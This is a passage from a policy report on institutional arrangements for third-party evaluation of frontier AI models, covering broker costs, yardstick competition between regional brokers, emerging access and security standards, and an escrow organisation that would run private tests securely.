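If coordination cost $1 million a year, two brokers on a shared platform would cost $20 million. That is 14 per cent more than a single broker would cost if it ran everything itself on standard contracts. Competition would have to cut the cost of each project by 21 per cent to make up the difference.

Two brokers on a shared platform also couldn't back each other up if the platform closed after a breach. Both would stop, and a team working to a release date would have no broker to use. The small reserve broker in the earlier cost comparison would therefore need its own system.

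### Judging two regional brokers against each other

Two brokers can keep each other's costs down even if they never compete for the same customer. Shleifer (1985) argues in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* that a monopoly whose price follows its own costs has little reason to reduce them, and proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of similar firms instead.

Suppose one broker serves North America and another serves Europe, each handling 100 projects a year. Under Shleifer's scheme, a funder pays each broker what the other spends per project. The European broker is considering scheduling software that would cost $400,000 a year and cut its other costs by $5,000 a project, or $500,000 in total. If the funder paid it according to its own costs, its income would fall by as much as its spending, and it would gain nothing. Because its income depends on the North American broker's costs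 instead, it keeps the $100,000 difference. The North American broker's fee then falls by $1,000 a project, which gives it a reason to buy the software too. Once both use it, both fees are lower and the funder gets the savings.

Each firm keeps the full gain from its improvements, so it makes those worth more than they cost. Shleifer shows that the scheme can also allow for observable differences between firms. If deep projects cost $90,000 more than simple ones, and they make up 40 per cent of the European broker's work but 10 per cent of the other broker's, the funder would add $27,000 to the European broker's fee. Shleifer saw a close parallel in Medicare, which pays American hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

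Two firms are very few for such a comparison. If both brokers reported costs of $100,000 a project while spending $90,000, each would keep $1 million a year, and the funder would have no third broker's costs to compare with theirs. The scheme also rewards any cut in spending, including one that makes researchers wait longer, so the funder would have to measure decision times and review a sample of refusals.

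*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* examines the ratchet effect, another difficulty for regulators who review a firm's terms every few years. A firm that reveals low costs can expect tougher terms at the next review, so it has a reason to hide its costs. Information from a comparable firm makes that harder.

Regional brokers would make sense if governments restricted access by nationality, as the United States did in June 2026. On a shared platform, a second broker would add $1.5 million a year in costs instead of $6.5 million, and comparing the two brokers would be fairer because both would use the same software. Researchers would still be unable to choose their broker.

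### Steps towards common standards

Several parts of a shared layer already exist, and the software is the most advanced of them. Beers and Toner describe uses of OpenMined's tools well beyond the enclave pilots, including a test programme with Reddit and joint analysis by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy. As more fields use the software, AI researchers have to pay for less of its upkeep.

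NIST, the parent agency of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says the results of the centre's March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices for evaluating AI. This could eventually give brokers and developers a common technical specification, but the announcement does not name any developer that has agreed to adopt the results.

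Hurel and colleagues found in May 2026 that there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They proposed work in three areas:

- Common language: one set of access levels, matched to the purposes of different evaluations.
- Common security practice: agreed rules for granting, monitoring and ending access, and for reporting breaches.
- Learning from experience: sharing information about security incidents, and revising the rules as evidence comes in.

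They also want rules in Europe, Britain and the United States to be compatible, so that evaluators who work across borders don't face contradictory requirements. If developers agreed on what the security assessment should cover, a broker could pass it once for all of them.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard on their list, such as enclaves, passwords that expire automatically and systems that block file exports. Five developers would therefore build five sets of safeguards. A shared platform could do much of this work, but their division of responsibilities does not include an independent operator. Adding one would be useful, because developers will want to know who is liable if the operator's safeguards fail.

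Vetting has made less progress. Hurel and colleagues point to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security researchers models with looser restrictions, but it covers only cybersecurity. Checks like these would be portable only if other companies recognised them.

Several organisations could agree on the standards. Hurel and colleagues mention the newly founded AI Evaluator Forum and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum) sets out its member companies' own practices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers common practices for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. A forum of evaluators would probably press for deeper access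 and a forum of developers for tighter security, so each would have trouble accepting a standard that the other wrote alone. Even under a joint standard, a developer could insist on its own checks unless it had agreed to accept those done by others.

### An escrow organisation

Safety researchers have also discussed a simpler shared platform, modelled on the escrow companies that hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers. An evaluator would send its private tests to an organisation that both sides trusted, and the developer would send a copy of its model. The organisation would run the tests on its own secure computers, report the score, and prove that it had deleted the tests and the model. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, already runs a similar system without the security. Competitors submit a model and receive its score on a hidden test.

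Deletion is hard to prove, because an organisation can show that it erased one copy without showing that it never made another. An enclave helps because attestation can confirm that the approved program erases the keys to the encrypted tests and model when it finishes, leaving any remaining copies unreadable. Without an enclave, the two sides would have to rely on very strict confidentiality contracts.

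Many developers would object to sending the model at all. Frontier models run on large, specially built systems, which the escrow organisation would have to reproduce. An outside inspector could instead set up the test in the developer's own data centre and take responsibility for deleting the tests and logs afterwards. This would address the main weakness of the double-blind pilot, in which Google vouched for its own machine. The inspector would need enough access and technical skill to check the machine independently.

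An escrow organisation that did no brokering or evaluation would be well placed to run the shared platform. Its fee would have to be the same whatever the score, and its contract would need the price limit and regular bidding that .com lacks. Like OpenSAFELY's method, this arrangement would suit finished tests better than open-ended searches of a model's activations, so most of the broker's work would remain.
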